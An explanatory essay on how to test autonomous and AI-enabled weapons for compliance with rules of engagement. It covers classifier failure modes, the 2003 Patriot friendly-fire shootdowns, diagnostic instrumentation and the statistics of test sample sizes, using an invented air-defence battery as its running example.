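CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) mentions reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine, but these don't show how well autonomous target recognition works in battle, because guiding a drone is a different task from deciding what it should hit. The Ukrainian company Aero Center told Military Times that an operator always commands the final strike, as did every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the publication. These claims come from manufacturers, which would not want to advertise that their drones choose whom to kill.

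If the claims are true, most of these drones are semi-autonomous, and their software only has to keep following the vehicle the operator chose if jamming cuts the connection. That is much easier than determining whether the vehicle is a legitimate target, because the software can follow it without identifying it. A high hit rate for these semi-autonomous drones would therefore be weak evidence about weapons that select their own targets. Many drones in Ukraine now avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control and reduces the need for autonomy.

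### Why accuracy falls

A classifier learns which patterns of pixels or echoes went with each label in its training data. It can fail when an object's pattern changes or when a different object produces the same pattern.

A change of viewpoint alters a target's appearance even in good weather. In a radar image, a vehicle appears as a set of bright points where corners and flat surfaces reflect the beam back. A different angle produces different bright points and changes the length of the vehicle's shadow. Shaya suspects that these features change fastest when the radar points steeply down, which would explain the poor results at 60 degrees, but has not tested the idea.

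Snow hides edges and changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. Foliage in summer covers vehicles that were visible in winter. Targets also change during war, as the turretless tanks show, and crews add armour, nets and cages that do not appear in the training images.

Unlike bad weather, an enemy looks for the conditions in which the classifier does worst and creates them on purpose. Average accuracy over a year of ordinary weather is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier will do against an enemy. Camouflage makes it miss real targets, and decoys make it report false ones. A cheap decoy succeeds against the battery if it draws an interceptor, even if no civilian is harmed. Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones is worse, because it gives engineers a reason to lower the decision threshold, and more real civilian vehicles then count as targets. Callahan mentions the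 reverse case, a commercial vehicle made to look like a military truck. Deceiving the classifier is easier if it relies on shortcuts such as background or paint colour, which are simpler to imitate than a tank.

Classifiers that use no images have the same weakness. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile, and its crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the Tornado's lack of an identifying signal. An aircraft that flies unexpectedly and sends no transponder signal is also an unfamiliar condition, and the invented battery will often meet such aircraft beside a civil air route.

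### Why people are harder to classify than vehicles

A tank remains a tank when its engine is off, but a person's status under the law of armed conflict can change in a second. Soldiers become unlawful targets as soon as they surrender or their wounds leave them unable to fight, even though they wear the same uniform and may still have a rifle beside them. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The correct label therefore depends on what someone is doing and why, and a single image may not show either.

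A man with a rifle on a hillside might be a fighter, a shepherd guarding his flock, a police officer or a medic, since the law lets medics carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Callahan notes that fighters may not wear uniform. If the man raises his arms, he could be surrendering or signalling to someone behind him. From a drone, the rifle may be only a few pixels long. The early Maven team had to decide whether to mark each detected person with a box or a solid blob, because a blob might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder.

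Training data also needs correct labels, which are harder to get for people than for vehicles. Testers can confirm that a vehicle is a T-72 by walking up to it, but to find out whether a stranger in old drone footage was a fighter, they usually have to trust the judgement of whoever watched it. According to Lawfare, a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after American forces misidentified them. Maven played no part in that decision. But a classifier trained on labels made by the same people would learn their mistakes, and a test that used those labels as ground truth would mark the mistakes as correct.

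In staged tests, actors surrender in the ways the script describes, but frightened people in a real battle may drop to the ground, run, freeze or wave a shirt. A classifier that recognised 99% of the actors would have shown only that it can recognise the scripted forms of surrender.

### What is still secret

Maven has been exempt from US Freedom of Information Act requests for years, and its budget is classified. The military figures that become public usually lack the number of trials, the definition of a correct answer or the test conditions. They are also selectively disclosed, because officials describe spectacular failures when they want better data and companies describe successes when they want contracts.

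Some of this evidence is also old. The Air Force result dates from 2021 and Maven's worst results in Ukraine from 2022. Software has improved a great deal since then, so current military classifiers may cope much better with snow. The radar studies are recent and anyone can check them, but they use academic networks on parked vehicles, with no enemy trying to hide anything. They show that a classifier can score almost perfectly in one place and fail in another nearby, but they don't establish the error rate of any weapon now in service.

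The most recent wartime figures count the targets struck. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the platform with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before. That figure does not show how many of the targets the software had identified correctly.

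## When a rule is broken, which part of the system failed?

A weapon can break its rules of engagement for reasons other than a poor classifier. If the hypothetical battery attacks an unidentified aircraft under weapons tight, the classifier may have labelled the aircraft hostile, or the software may have applied the wrong control status. Both faults produce the same test score but need different repairs, because retraining the classifier would not correct the control status.

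### Perceiving, reasoning and selecting

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues wrote *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that advises the US government. The paper divides a machine's decision-making into perceiving, reasoning and selecting. In the battery, perceiving turns sensor readings into a track and a label, such as "hostile drone, 8 kilometres from the depot". Reasoning checks that label against the control status, the zone and the likely fall of debris to work out which actions are allowed. Selecting picks one of them, such as firing now or waiting. The paper avoids the word "decide" for the last stage because a machine makes decisions in all three. When perceiving, for example, it has to decide whether a radar echo is an object at all.

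Sparrow and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but had not tried to avoid the collision. Before investigators had finished, they listed several possible reasons. The car might have mistaken the pedestrian for a plastic bag, which would be flawed perception. It might have predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, which would be poor reasoning. Or it might have recognised the danger but left the braking to the safety driver, because its designers did not want it to stop for every false alarm. Each explanation is consistent with the collision, but each calls for a different repair.

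Sparrow and colleagues argue that running more missions and counting the failures cannot establish that a system is dependable, because there are too many possible situations to test or sample. Testers therefore need to know why the system behaved as it did before they can judge how it will behave elsewhere.

### A wrong picture or a wrong conclusion

A machine's world model is its stored picture of its current surroundings. To tell flawed perception from poor reasoning, testers compare the whole model with ground truth, as they do with the battery's labels. If the model was right and the battery still broke a rule, the fault lies in a later stage.

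The comparison is hard because the world model may not resemble anything a person would recognise, so someone has to translate it. How accurate the world model must be depends on the mission. An error of 200 metres in a drone's position is harmless in the middle of the battery's zone but serious at the edge of the town.

A world model can also be correct but incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a car that measures its tyres' grip but not the temperature, and so may brake badly on ice. If the battery's world model had no entry for wind, the battery might drop debris on the town even though everything in the model was true. The battery would need a source of wind data, and better software would not help without one.

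### Running the encounters again with a correct picture

Comparing the world model with ground truth can show errors in the model, but not whether they caused the violation. To find out, testers can run the same encounters twice, first with the battery using its own sensors, and then with a correct picture put straight into the world model, bypassing the sensors and the classifier. Violations that disappear in the second run came from perception, and those that remain came from reasoning or selecting.

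When testers give the battery a correct picture, they should supply a drone's true position and speed, but only the label that the available evidence supported. An enemy drone too far away for the sensors to identify counts as unidentified in the decision table. If the testers labeled it hostile, the battery might attack it under weapons tight, and the testers would have caused the violation themselves.

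In the 200 invented encounters under weapons tight, the battery made six prohibited engagements and missed five required attacks. The second run might change those results as follows.

| | Errors with real sensors | Disappeared | Remained | New | Errors with a correct picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited engagements | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Required attacks missed | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

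Five of the six prohibited engagements disappear in the second run, so perception caused most of the wrongful attacks. Both runs have five missed attacks, but three of the original five disappear and three new ones replace them. A tester who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that perception had nothing to do with the missed attacks.

The new errors appear because two faults had been cancelling each other out. Suppose the battery's orders require it to attack any drone within 5 kilometres of the depot, but a programmer entered 4.7, and the radar reports every drone as 300 metres closer than it is. A drone that turns back at 4.8 kilometres appears to be at 4.5, so the battery correctly attacks it. Given the true distance, the battery treats the attack as optional and lets the drone go. Repairing only the radar would therefore make the battery miss required attacks that it used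 to make.

Some cancelling errors don't show up in either run. In an earlier example, the battery mistook a hostile drone for a civil aircraft and attacked it anyway. When the testers correct the label, the attack is allowed, so they don't learn that the software fires at aircraft it has labelled civil. Testers can catch this fault by checking every action against the label the battery was using at the time. They can also supply wrong labels on purpose and see whether the battery follows the rules for those labels.

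To separate reasoning from selecting, the testers can rerun the six tests that still fail and also supply the set of allowed actions. Suppose five now pass. In those five, the software had misapplied the rules. In the sixth, the battery still doesn't make a required attack, even though attacking is the only action in the supplied set, so the fault is in selecting. The software might, for instance, give saving missiles priority over everything else.

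As in a paired test, testers should repeat each encounter several times, because an error can disappear by chance. An error can also disappear because the correct picture arrived sooner, or with more confidence, than the classifier's would have. Testers can reduce this problem by delaying the data and attaching realistic confidence scores. Some systems have nowhere to insert a picture, because a single neural network turns camera images directly into actions. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that the three stages may not divide cleanly in some kinds of AI.

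### Bad algorithms or bad training data

If perception is at fault, engineers still have to find out why. Sparrow and colleagues describe a classifier trained on pictures of cats that include only house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars. Its design is sound and its code has no bugs, but it needs more training pictures.

Rare objects make the cause harder to find. Engineers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of common and rare objects, reusing the rare examples when they have few. If they have only 12 photographs of air ambulances and use each one 100 times, the classifier may learn the paint scheme of one particular helicopter. The usual check, cross-validation, trains the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest, but it gives little warning here because copies of the same photographs end up in both parts.

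Sparrow and colleagues suggest experimenting with different algorithms and different ways of sampling the data. In the simplest version, engineers train the same algorithm on better data, then a different algorithm on the original data, and see which change removes more errors.

Engineers cannot fix every perception failure, as Sparrow and colleagues show with Doppler radar, which detects movement. Fast vehicles stand out from the ground, so a radar that misses them has a fault that engineers can repair. Slow vehicles are harder to tell from objects moving in the wind, so engineers have to trade false alarms against missed vehicles. A stationary vehicle may look exactly like something in the background, in which case no design using that sensor will find it. If a test report lists only "perception failure", a commander cannot tell whether to wait for a repair, accept a compromise or keep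 the weapon away from such targets.

### What the system must record

Testers can do little of this without records from inside the weapon. Section 5.5.1 of the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems calls the necessary tools cognitive instrumentation. Engineers build them into the system to capture its sensor readings, its internal picture of the environment and the steps that led to each decision, during operations as well as tests. For the battery, the records should include at least:

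- the raw radar, camera and friend-or-foe data
- every track, with its label and the classifier's confidence
- the control status and rules of engagement that the software was applying
- the actions it treated as allowed, and how it ranked them
- what the operator's screen showed, and what the operator did

All log entries need timestamps from the same clock. If the clocks for the radar and command logs differ by three seconds, testers cannot tell whether the battery carried out a new order within two seconds.

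The guidebook warns that this instrumentation is expensive, complicates testing and may produce an overwhelming amount of data. It also says that resources for the instrumentation are lacking. Sparrow and colleagues add that military systems often have little room, weight or power to spare for recording equipment.

Even complete records may not explain what a learned component did. If a programmer wrote the zone check by hand, the log can show that the battery measured 10.4 kilometres, compared it with a limit of 10 and ruled out the attack. A neural network reaches a label through a very large number of calculations, and most of the individual numbers mean nothing to a person. The log can preserve them all without revealing whether the network responded to the aircraft's wings or to the clouds behind it. According to the guidebook, testers may also need separate methods for explaining AI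 decisions. Sparrow and colleagues note that such methods need detailed access to the network's structure and numerical weights, so buyers should secure that access in the contract. Experiments can also help: Shaya blanked out the vehicles and discovered how much radar classifiers could learn from the ground, which no log would have shown.

### The Tornado

The best-documented case for this kind of diagnosis is the Patriot, the American air-defence system that shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet in 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March and had just begun to descend. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation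 missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The battery sent a friend-or-foe query and received no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence.

The Patriot classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal, and the descending Tornado met all the criteria. In that sense, the software worked as its programmers intended. The inquiry found fault with the criteria themselves, among many other things.

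| What went wrong | What the inquiry concluded |
|---|---|
| The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | They should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat |
| The rules of engagement allowed self-defence against anything classified as such a missile | They were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply | A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the attack |
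| The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query | This made the accident more likely |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly |
| The crew's training had taught them to fire early and trust the system | If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |
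| Planners had not taken the batteries' positions into account when writing flight procedures | The Tornado might have flown a different route |

The aircrew could not have known about the fault, because some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The equipment had passed a check before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The aircrew had a procedure for flying without the equipment, but the procedure could not help them because they thought the equipment was working.

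The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery was following its self-defence rules of engagement when it shot down a friendly aircraft. A test that measured only compliance might therefore have counted the launch as correct. When following the rules leads to a result like this, the commander may need to change them.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, some commanders wanted a second check before each launch. They kept their batteries in automatic mode, in which the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the US Army's study of the human errors in both shootings, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed.

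Radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only that they should prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

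An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that unfair and accuses the board of judging in hindsight. He had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but he has a good case because in one mode an order to get ready was also an order to fire, which made such mistakes likely.

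### Why the classifier was not the only fault

If testers replayed either shooting with a correct picture, the screen would show no missile and the Patriot would not fire. They could correctly attribute both losses to perception, but the replays would show only that better perception would have prevented the attacks. A working friend-or-foe reply would also have saved the Tornado, and a separate command for firing would probably have saved the F/A-18. Testers should therefore also try correcting other parts of the system, while leaving the wrong label in place, to see whether each part could have stopped the mistake.

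The number of aircraft involved makes these other safeguards essential. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were deployed. It estimated that the Patriots had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, a system that made a fatal mistake once in a million would still shoot down two friendly aircraft. In the same period, 9 of the Patriots' 11 engagements were against enemy missiles.

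The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that Patriot batteries received too little information from other air-defence systems and could be "very much alone". It recommended giving operators more control. However, the board could not fully reconstruct the incidents because the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes the British inquiry's delay partly to the difficulty of getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use.

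### What testing had found and what it had missed

Testers had already seen several of these faults. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of operational testing, as saying that joint tests in the early 1990s had revealed communications problems when air-defence systems were used to tell friend from foe. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

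*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had also shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested that assumption.

This gap in testing remained visible after the war. A weapon can hit every target in a firing test without showing that it would spare an aircraft it should not attack. *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, a 2005 assessment by the Pentagon's test office, describes five flight tests that year, all of which involved firing at a target. It also calls for simulators that would present the Patriot with realistic numbers of targets and friendly aircraft, and for trials during joint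 exercises with many types of aircraft.

### Testing the operator as part of the system

An operator may overlook a threat without being careless. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the radar may have missed it, or the software may have misclassified it, rated it too low for an alert, or drawn attention to it poorly. The time available also matters, since a minute might be enough to call a neighbouring battery but ten seconds is barely enough to read the screen. The Tornado's attackers had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, or less than ten seconds, according to Hawley's 2007 account. The two figures may be measured from different moments.

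Testers can measure how often operators catch the software's mistakes. Suppose they hide 50 wrongful attacks among 1,000 correct ones in an exercise, and the battery's operators stop 20 of the 50. The operators have caught 40% of the errors, so if the software alone has a prohibited engagement rate of 4%, the rate for the software and operators together is 2.4%. Testers should also count the correct attacks that the operators stopped, because operators who rejected every attack would catch every mistake.

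Testers can then repeat the exercise with a better display. If operators stop 45 of the 50 wrongful attacks when the screen also shows the civil air route, most of the original failures came from missing information. If they still stop only 20, the cause may be too little time, poor training or too much trust in the machine. Real crews would probably stop a smaller share than the 40% stopped in the first exercise. Nearly one attack in twenty was wrong in that exercise, and operators who see errors that often will keep looking for them, whereas a real crew may watch the screen for months without seeing one.

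Test crews must also have the training that ordinary crews will receive. Hawley's team observed a 2006 test of new Patriot software in which the crews had completed their training events but had not reached the required standard, so it was hard to judge whether the new software was any better. Simulated shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common in that test. The Army later began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

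## What test data are needed, and how much?

A weapon in service will meet far more situations than testers can try. The Department of Defense estimates in section 4.2.12 of its guidebook on autonomous systems that weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly forces could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. Testers therefore have to choose encounters carefully, record them fully and work out how strong a conclusion the results can support.

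### What to record in each encounter

The record should let someone who was not at the test work out what the rules allowed and whether the battery complied. The example below is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | Light aircraft with a test pilot, 7 km west of the depot, position logged every second |
| Operating conditions | Dusk, light rain, visibility 6 km, no jamming |
| Rules in force | Weapons free until 18:42:07, then weapons tight |
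| Sensor output and confidence | One radar track, 212 camera images, no friend-or-foe reply; "unidentified", 71% |
| Internal decision | Attack allowed until 18:42:10, but waiting ranked higher |
| Action | Held fire |
| Operator input | None |
| Outcome | Aircraft flew on |
| Software version | 4.2, with the classifier trained in March |

The aircraft was not harmed, but the software kept treating an attack as allowed for three seconds after the order arrived, one second longer than the battery's orders permit. If testers had recorded only the action and the outcome, they would have missed the fault.

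Testers also need to know how each version was trained. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires planners to state when, how and how often engineers train each model, including any training during the test. Planners must also state which data are real and which are synthetic.

Testers should keep records of encounters that went wrong, for instance because a target drone crashed. If they decide whether an encounter counts only after seeing its result, they may discard failures without meaning to.

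The test team needs to settle the data format early. In section 4.2.7 of its guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that manufacturers may use their own labels and formats, or refuse to share important data by claiming they are proprietary. A team that discovers these problems after the flights may be unable to match the battery's log to its own.

### Who should hold the test data

A classifier may label a training image correctly because it has in effect memorised that image, so its score on training data is a poor guide to how well it will classify new aircraft.

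The Department of Defense's manual separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on a training set and adjust its settings with a validation set. They share a test set with the testers, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers also keep an independent test set, which shares no examples with the other sets and which the developers never see. This set should contain both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of examples, and it should grow over time.

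Developers can fit a system to a test without cheating. If they know that the battery will face an air ambulance approaching from the north in rain, they will make sure it handles that case. The same thing happens more slowly when testers report which encounters the battery failed, because the developers fix those cases and the encounters no longer test anything new. Testers can instead describe the fault in general terms, such as "mistakes ambulances for drones in rain", and retest with encounters they have not used before.

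Test and training sets that share no examples can still overlap, because near-duplicates, such as successive video frames or Shaya's radar images from neighbouring angles, count as different examples. It is safer to reserve some aircraft, sites and dates entirely for testing. Testers need to see the training data to check for overlap, although the developers must not see the independent test set. The manual therefore tells test organisations to seek access to the training data, the models and the training methods through the contract.

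The manual's procedures exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because methods for testing them are less mature.

### Which encounters to include

The encounters should cover every control status and both sides of every limit. For the battery, they should include aircraft just inside and just outside the 10-kilometre zone, the 5-kilometre line within which the battery must attack hostile drones, and the edge of the town. Testers learn little from an aircraft in the middle of the zone about whether the software measures the boundary correctly.

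In test data, protected objects that resemble targets matter more than obviously harmless ones. Fifty airliners at cruising height are easy to leave alone, but a low, slow air ambulance, a hobbyist's drone or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is a much harder test. A mistake with any of these could kill someone or start a dispute with an ally.

Testers should change the rules during some encounters, sometimes twice in quick succession. They should also cut communications. Suppose the battery must switch from weapons free to weapons tight after 30 seconds without contact with headquarters. Testers can break the link while a light aircraft is approaching and check whether it does. They should also test what happens when the link is restored, because a delayed order for weapons free may arrive after a newer order for weapons tight. The battery should follow the order that the commander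 issued most recently, even if an older one arrives later.

An enemy who learns is the hardest thing to include. According to the Department of Defense, realistic data on how adversaries would behave in a future war are unavailable, and adversaries conceal their plans and mislead observers. Porter and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly an adversary can find a way to exploit the system and how quickly its owners can respond. To test the battery, testers could give a team of pilots and engineers some drones and let them make repeated attempts to get past it. If the team takes three days to find a flight path that the battery ignores, and the manufacturer takes three weeks to correct the software, the enemy will usually be ahead.

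If the team succeeded by flying its drones like air ambulances, correcting the weapon may endanger real ambulances. Testers should therefore repeat the encounters with protected aircraft after every such correction.

### How many encounters without a failure?

Suppose the battery makes a prohibited engagement in a share p of the encounters in which the rules forbid an attack. The chance that it makes none in n independent encounters is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need enough encounters to bring that chance down to 5%:

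(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Rounding up gives the following numbers.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Encounters needed with no prohibited engagement |
|---|---|
| Rate below 1% | 299 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Rate below 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of encounters needed is about 3 ÷ p, so each tenfold reduction in the rate takes about ten times as many encounters. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, at least 95% of such tests would include a prohibited engagement. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this battery's rate is below 1%.

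If testers allow one prohibited engagement, they need 473 encounters to support a rate below 1%, and if they allow two, they need 628. Allowing for a failure is often wise, because a test that allows none rejects many good systems. A battery with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a failure. Even with a true rate of 0.1%, it passes only 74% of the time.

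The earlier invented results also establish little. Under weapons tight, the battery attacked none of the 50 friendly and civil aircraft, but by the formula this supports only the claim that it would attack fewer than 5.8% of such aircraft. Across all aircraft that the rules protected, it made 6 prohibited engagements in 150 encounters, a rate of 4% with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 8.5%.

Only encounters in which the rules forbid an attack count towards these totals. Under weapons free, the rules forbade an attack in 70 of the 200 invented encounters, so testers using the same mix would need about 855 encounters to get 299 that count.

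The encounters must also be independent. Suppose testers fly 30 aircraft past the battery ten times each. Like the images in a single track, the ten passes of one aircraft tend to succeed or fail together. A standard rough correction divides the number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes per aircraft and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 passes count as about 107 independent encounters. If none of them fails, the testers can claim a failure rate below 2.8%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent encounters would support.

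Repeated attempts also weaken the claim. Suppose a manufacturer submits 20 versions of the software, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and each faces 299 new encounters. Any one version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A report that mentions only the successful version would be misleading, so testers should publish the number of attempts.

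### Covering combinations of conditions

A rate below 1% overall can hide a much higher rate in one set of conditions, so the number of encounters testers need depends on how detailed a claim they want to make. For example, checking the battery under 3 control statuses, with 4 types of aircraft, in 5 kinds of weather and at 3 ranges means covering 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 180 combinations.

| Claim of a rate below 1% | Encounters needed with no failure |
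|---|---|
| On average, over a fixed mix of conditions | 299 |
| For each control status | 897 |
| For each status with each type of aircraft | 3,588 |
| For each of the 180 combinations | 53,820 |

At 40 encounters a day, the testing in the last line would take more than three and a half years of daily work. It would also be almost impossible to pass, since a battery with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every combination would fail about 54 times. The total treats all the combinations alike, although some involve hostile drones that the battery is allowed to attack. In those, testers would have to count other errors, such as missed attacks.

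Combinatorial testing requires far fewer runs. Testers make sure that every pair of settings occurs together at least once, rather than running every combination many times. Five kinds of weather and four types of aircraft already form 20 pairs, so the plan needs at least 20 runs, and in this case 20 are enough.

| Weather | Hostile drone | Light aircraft | Airliner | Air ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
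| Clear | Hold, near | Tight, far | Free, middle | Hold, near |
| Cloud | Tight, middle | Free, near | Hold, far | Tight, middle |
| Rain | Free, far | Hold, middle | Tight, near | Free, far |
| Fog | Hold, near | Tight, far | Free, middle | Hold, near |
| Snow | Tight, middle | Free, near | Hold, far | Tight, middle |

The plan pairs every status with every kind of weather, every range with every aircraft, and so on. It is good at finding faults that one or two settings can trigger, such as a camera that fails in fog or software that ignores weapons hold when a light aircraft appears. But it can't provide a failure rate, because each full combination of settings occurs at most once. It can also miss faults that take three settings to trigger. For example, the air ambulance comes near only under weapons hold, so these runs would never reveal a battery that attacks nearby ambulances under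 weapons free. Covering every set of three settings would take at least 60 runs.

### Learning more from each encounter

A designed experiment varies several conditions at once in a planned pattern so that testers can separate the effect of each. The Department of Defense recommends such experiments in section 5.1.2 of its guidebook as a way to get the most information from the fewest tests.

Suppose engineers want to know how rain and distance affect the battery's classifier. They show it 400 aircraft, 100 in each of the four combinations of weather and distance. It mislabels 2 of the nearby aircraft in clear weather, 4 nearby in rain, 5 far away in clear weather, and 20 far away in rain. If the engineers had changed only one condition at a time, they would have seen rain add two errors and distance add three, and would probably have predicted about seven errors for distant aircraft in rain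 instead of 20. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction, and testers can find it only by changing both conditions together.

Engineers can then fit a statistical model to the results and estimate the error rate in conditions they tested little or not at all. For example, they could use results at 4 and 8 kilometres to estimate the error rate at 6. This estimate is reliable only if performance changes smoothly between 4 and 8 kilometres. If the camera switches lenses at 6 kilometres, the error rate may jump there, and the model will not show the jump.

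Testers should choose the order of the runs at random where the weather permits. If they ran all the rainy encounters in the last week, after a software update, they could not tell the effect of the rain from that of the update.

### Stopping early and using earlier results

Testers often look at results before a trial ends, which can make the calculation wrong. Suppose they plan 299 encounters, see one prohibited engagement, and extend the trial to 473 because a trial of that size allows for one. Each number is correct on its own, but the extension gives a battery with a true rate of 1% a second chance to pass, raising its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

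Sequential testing solves this by fixing the rules for stopping in advance. In the method Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, testers compare two possible rates of prohibited engagements, such as 0.1% and 1%, and keep a running score. Each encounter without a prohibited engagement lowers the score by 0.009, the logarithm of 0.999 ÷ 0.99. Each prohibited engagement raises it by 2.3, the logarithm of 0.01 ÷ 0.001. For a 5% risk of error in either direction, testers stop and accept the battery if the score falls to −2.94, or stop and reject it if the score reaches 2.94.

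The battery passes after 326 encounters with no prohibited engagements, or after 581 with one. If a second prohibited engagement occurs by the 185th encounter, testing ends and the battery fails. Stopping early saves the most testing on bad systems. A battery that wrongly attacks 4% of the time would make its second prohibited engagement after about 50 encounters on average, and the testers could send it back without flying hundreds more.

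Bayesian methods let testers include what they already know. They begin with a prior, a statement of how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and update it as results arrive. If they start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n encounters without a failure:

probability that the rate is above p = (1 − p)^(n + 1)

This falls to 5% for a rate of 1% after 298 encounters, almost the same number as before. But suppose the battery had already completed 200 encounters without a failure in developmental tests. If testers count these in full, they need only 98 more. If they count each as half an encounter, because conditions on the developer's range were easier, they need 198 more.

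This approach estimates the probability that the rate is low enough, which is what commanders usually ask. But it can make a weak case look strong, because the 200 earlier encounters might involve older software or a range with no civil traffic, and the choice to give them full or half weight is a judgement. Testers should show the result under several priors, including one that ignores the earlier data. If the battery passes only with the most generous prior, it needs more tests.

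### Searching for failures

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare faults. If an error occurs in one encounter in 10,000, testers need nearly 30,000 random encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A directed search uses each result to choose the next encounter, and concentrates on conditions where the system seems close to failing.

Suppose that under weapons tight the battery holds fire when a light aircraft flies past at 100 kilometres per hour, but labels it hostile and attacks at 180. Testers try 140, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. After five runs they know the speed at which the battery starts to attack to within 2.5 kilometres per hour. If many light aircraft cruise above that speed, the testers have found a serious fault. This kind of search usually needs recorded or simulated encounters, because nobody can repeat a real flight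 with only the speed changed.

The Department of Defense describes two further methods in its guidebook. Automatic domain randomisation varies many details at once, such as lighting, terrain and sensor noise, which produces situations a planner might not think of. Failure path testing gives the system invalid inputs or broken equipment to see whether it fails safely. For the battery, that could mean a track with an impossible speed, a full memory, or two contradictory orders in the same second.

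A search for failures helps engineers find and repair faults, but it doesn't measure how often the weapon would fail on a mission. If a search of 1,000 encounters finds 40 prohibited engagements, the 4% reflects how well the testers chose encounters likely to cause failures. A search that finds none doesn't establish a low failure rate either, since the testers may have chosen the wrong encounters. Testers measure the rate after the repairs, using a separate set of encounters.

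### When nobody knows the true mix of situations

All the sample sizes above assume that the test encounters resemble those the weapon will meet. Sparrow and colleagues argue that an autonomous system could face too many situations to sample, and that nobody is likely to know their true distribution, even without an enemy trying to create awkward ones. They count everything in the system's memory, and the many ways its software might process it, as part of the situation, so they think even designed experiments cannot guarantee coverage.

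The battery's error rate can rise sharply when the mix of aircraft changes, even if the battery itself does not. Suppose it wrongly attacks 20% of air ambulances but only 0.1% of other protected aircraft. If ambulances make up 1% of protected aircraft in the test, its overall rate of wrongful attacks is 0.3%, and it has about a 41% chance of passing 299 encounters without a failure. After a heavy attack on the town, ambulances might make up 20% of the protected aircraft nearby, which would raise the rate to 4.1%.

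Testers could reveal this problem by reporting results separately for each kind of aircraft, but they can only do this for factors that someone has already listed. The objection becomes more serious when an army buys many copies of the same weapon. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. For example, a hundred identical batteries might all misjudge a new model of ambulance on the day it enters service, whereas human crews would make different mistakes.

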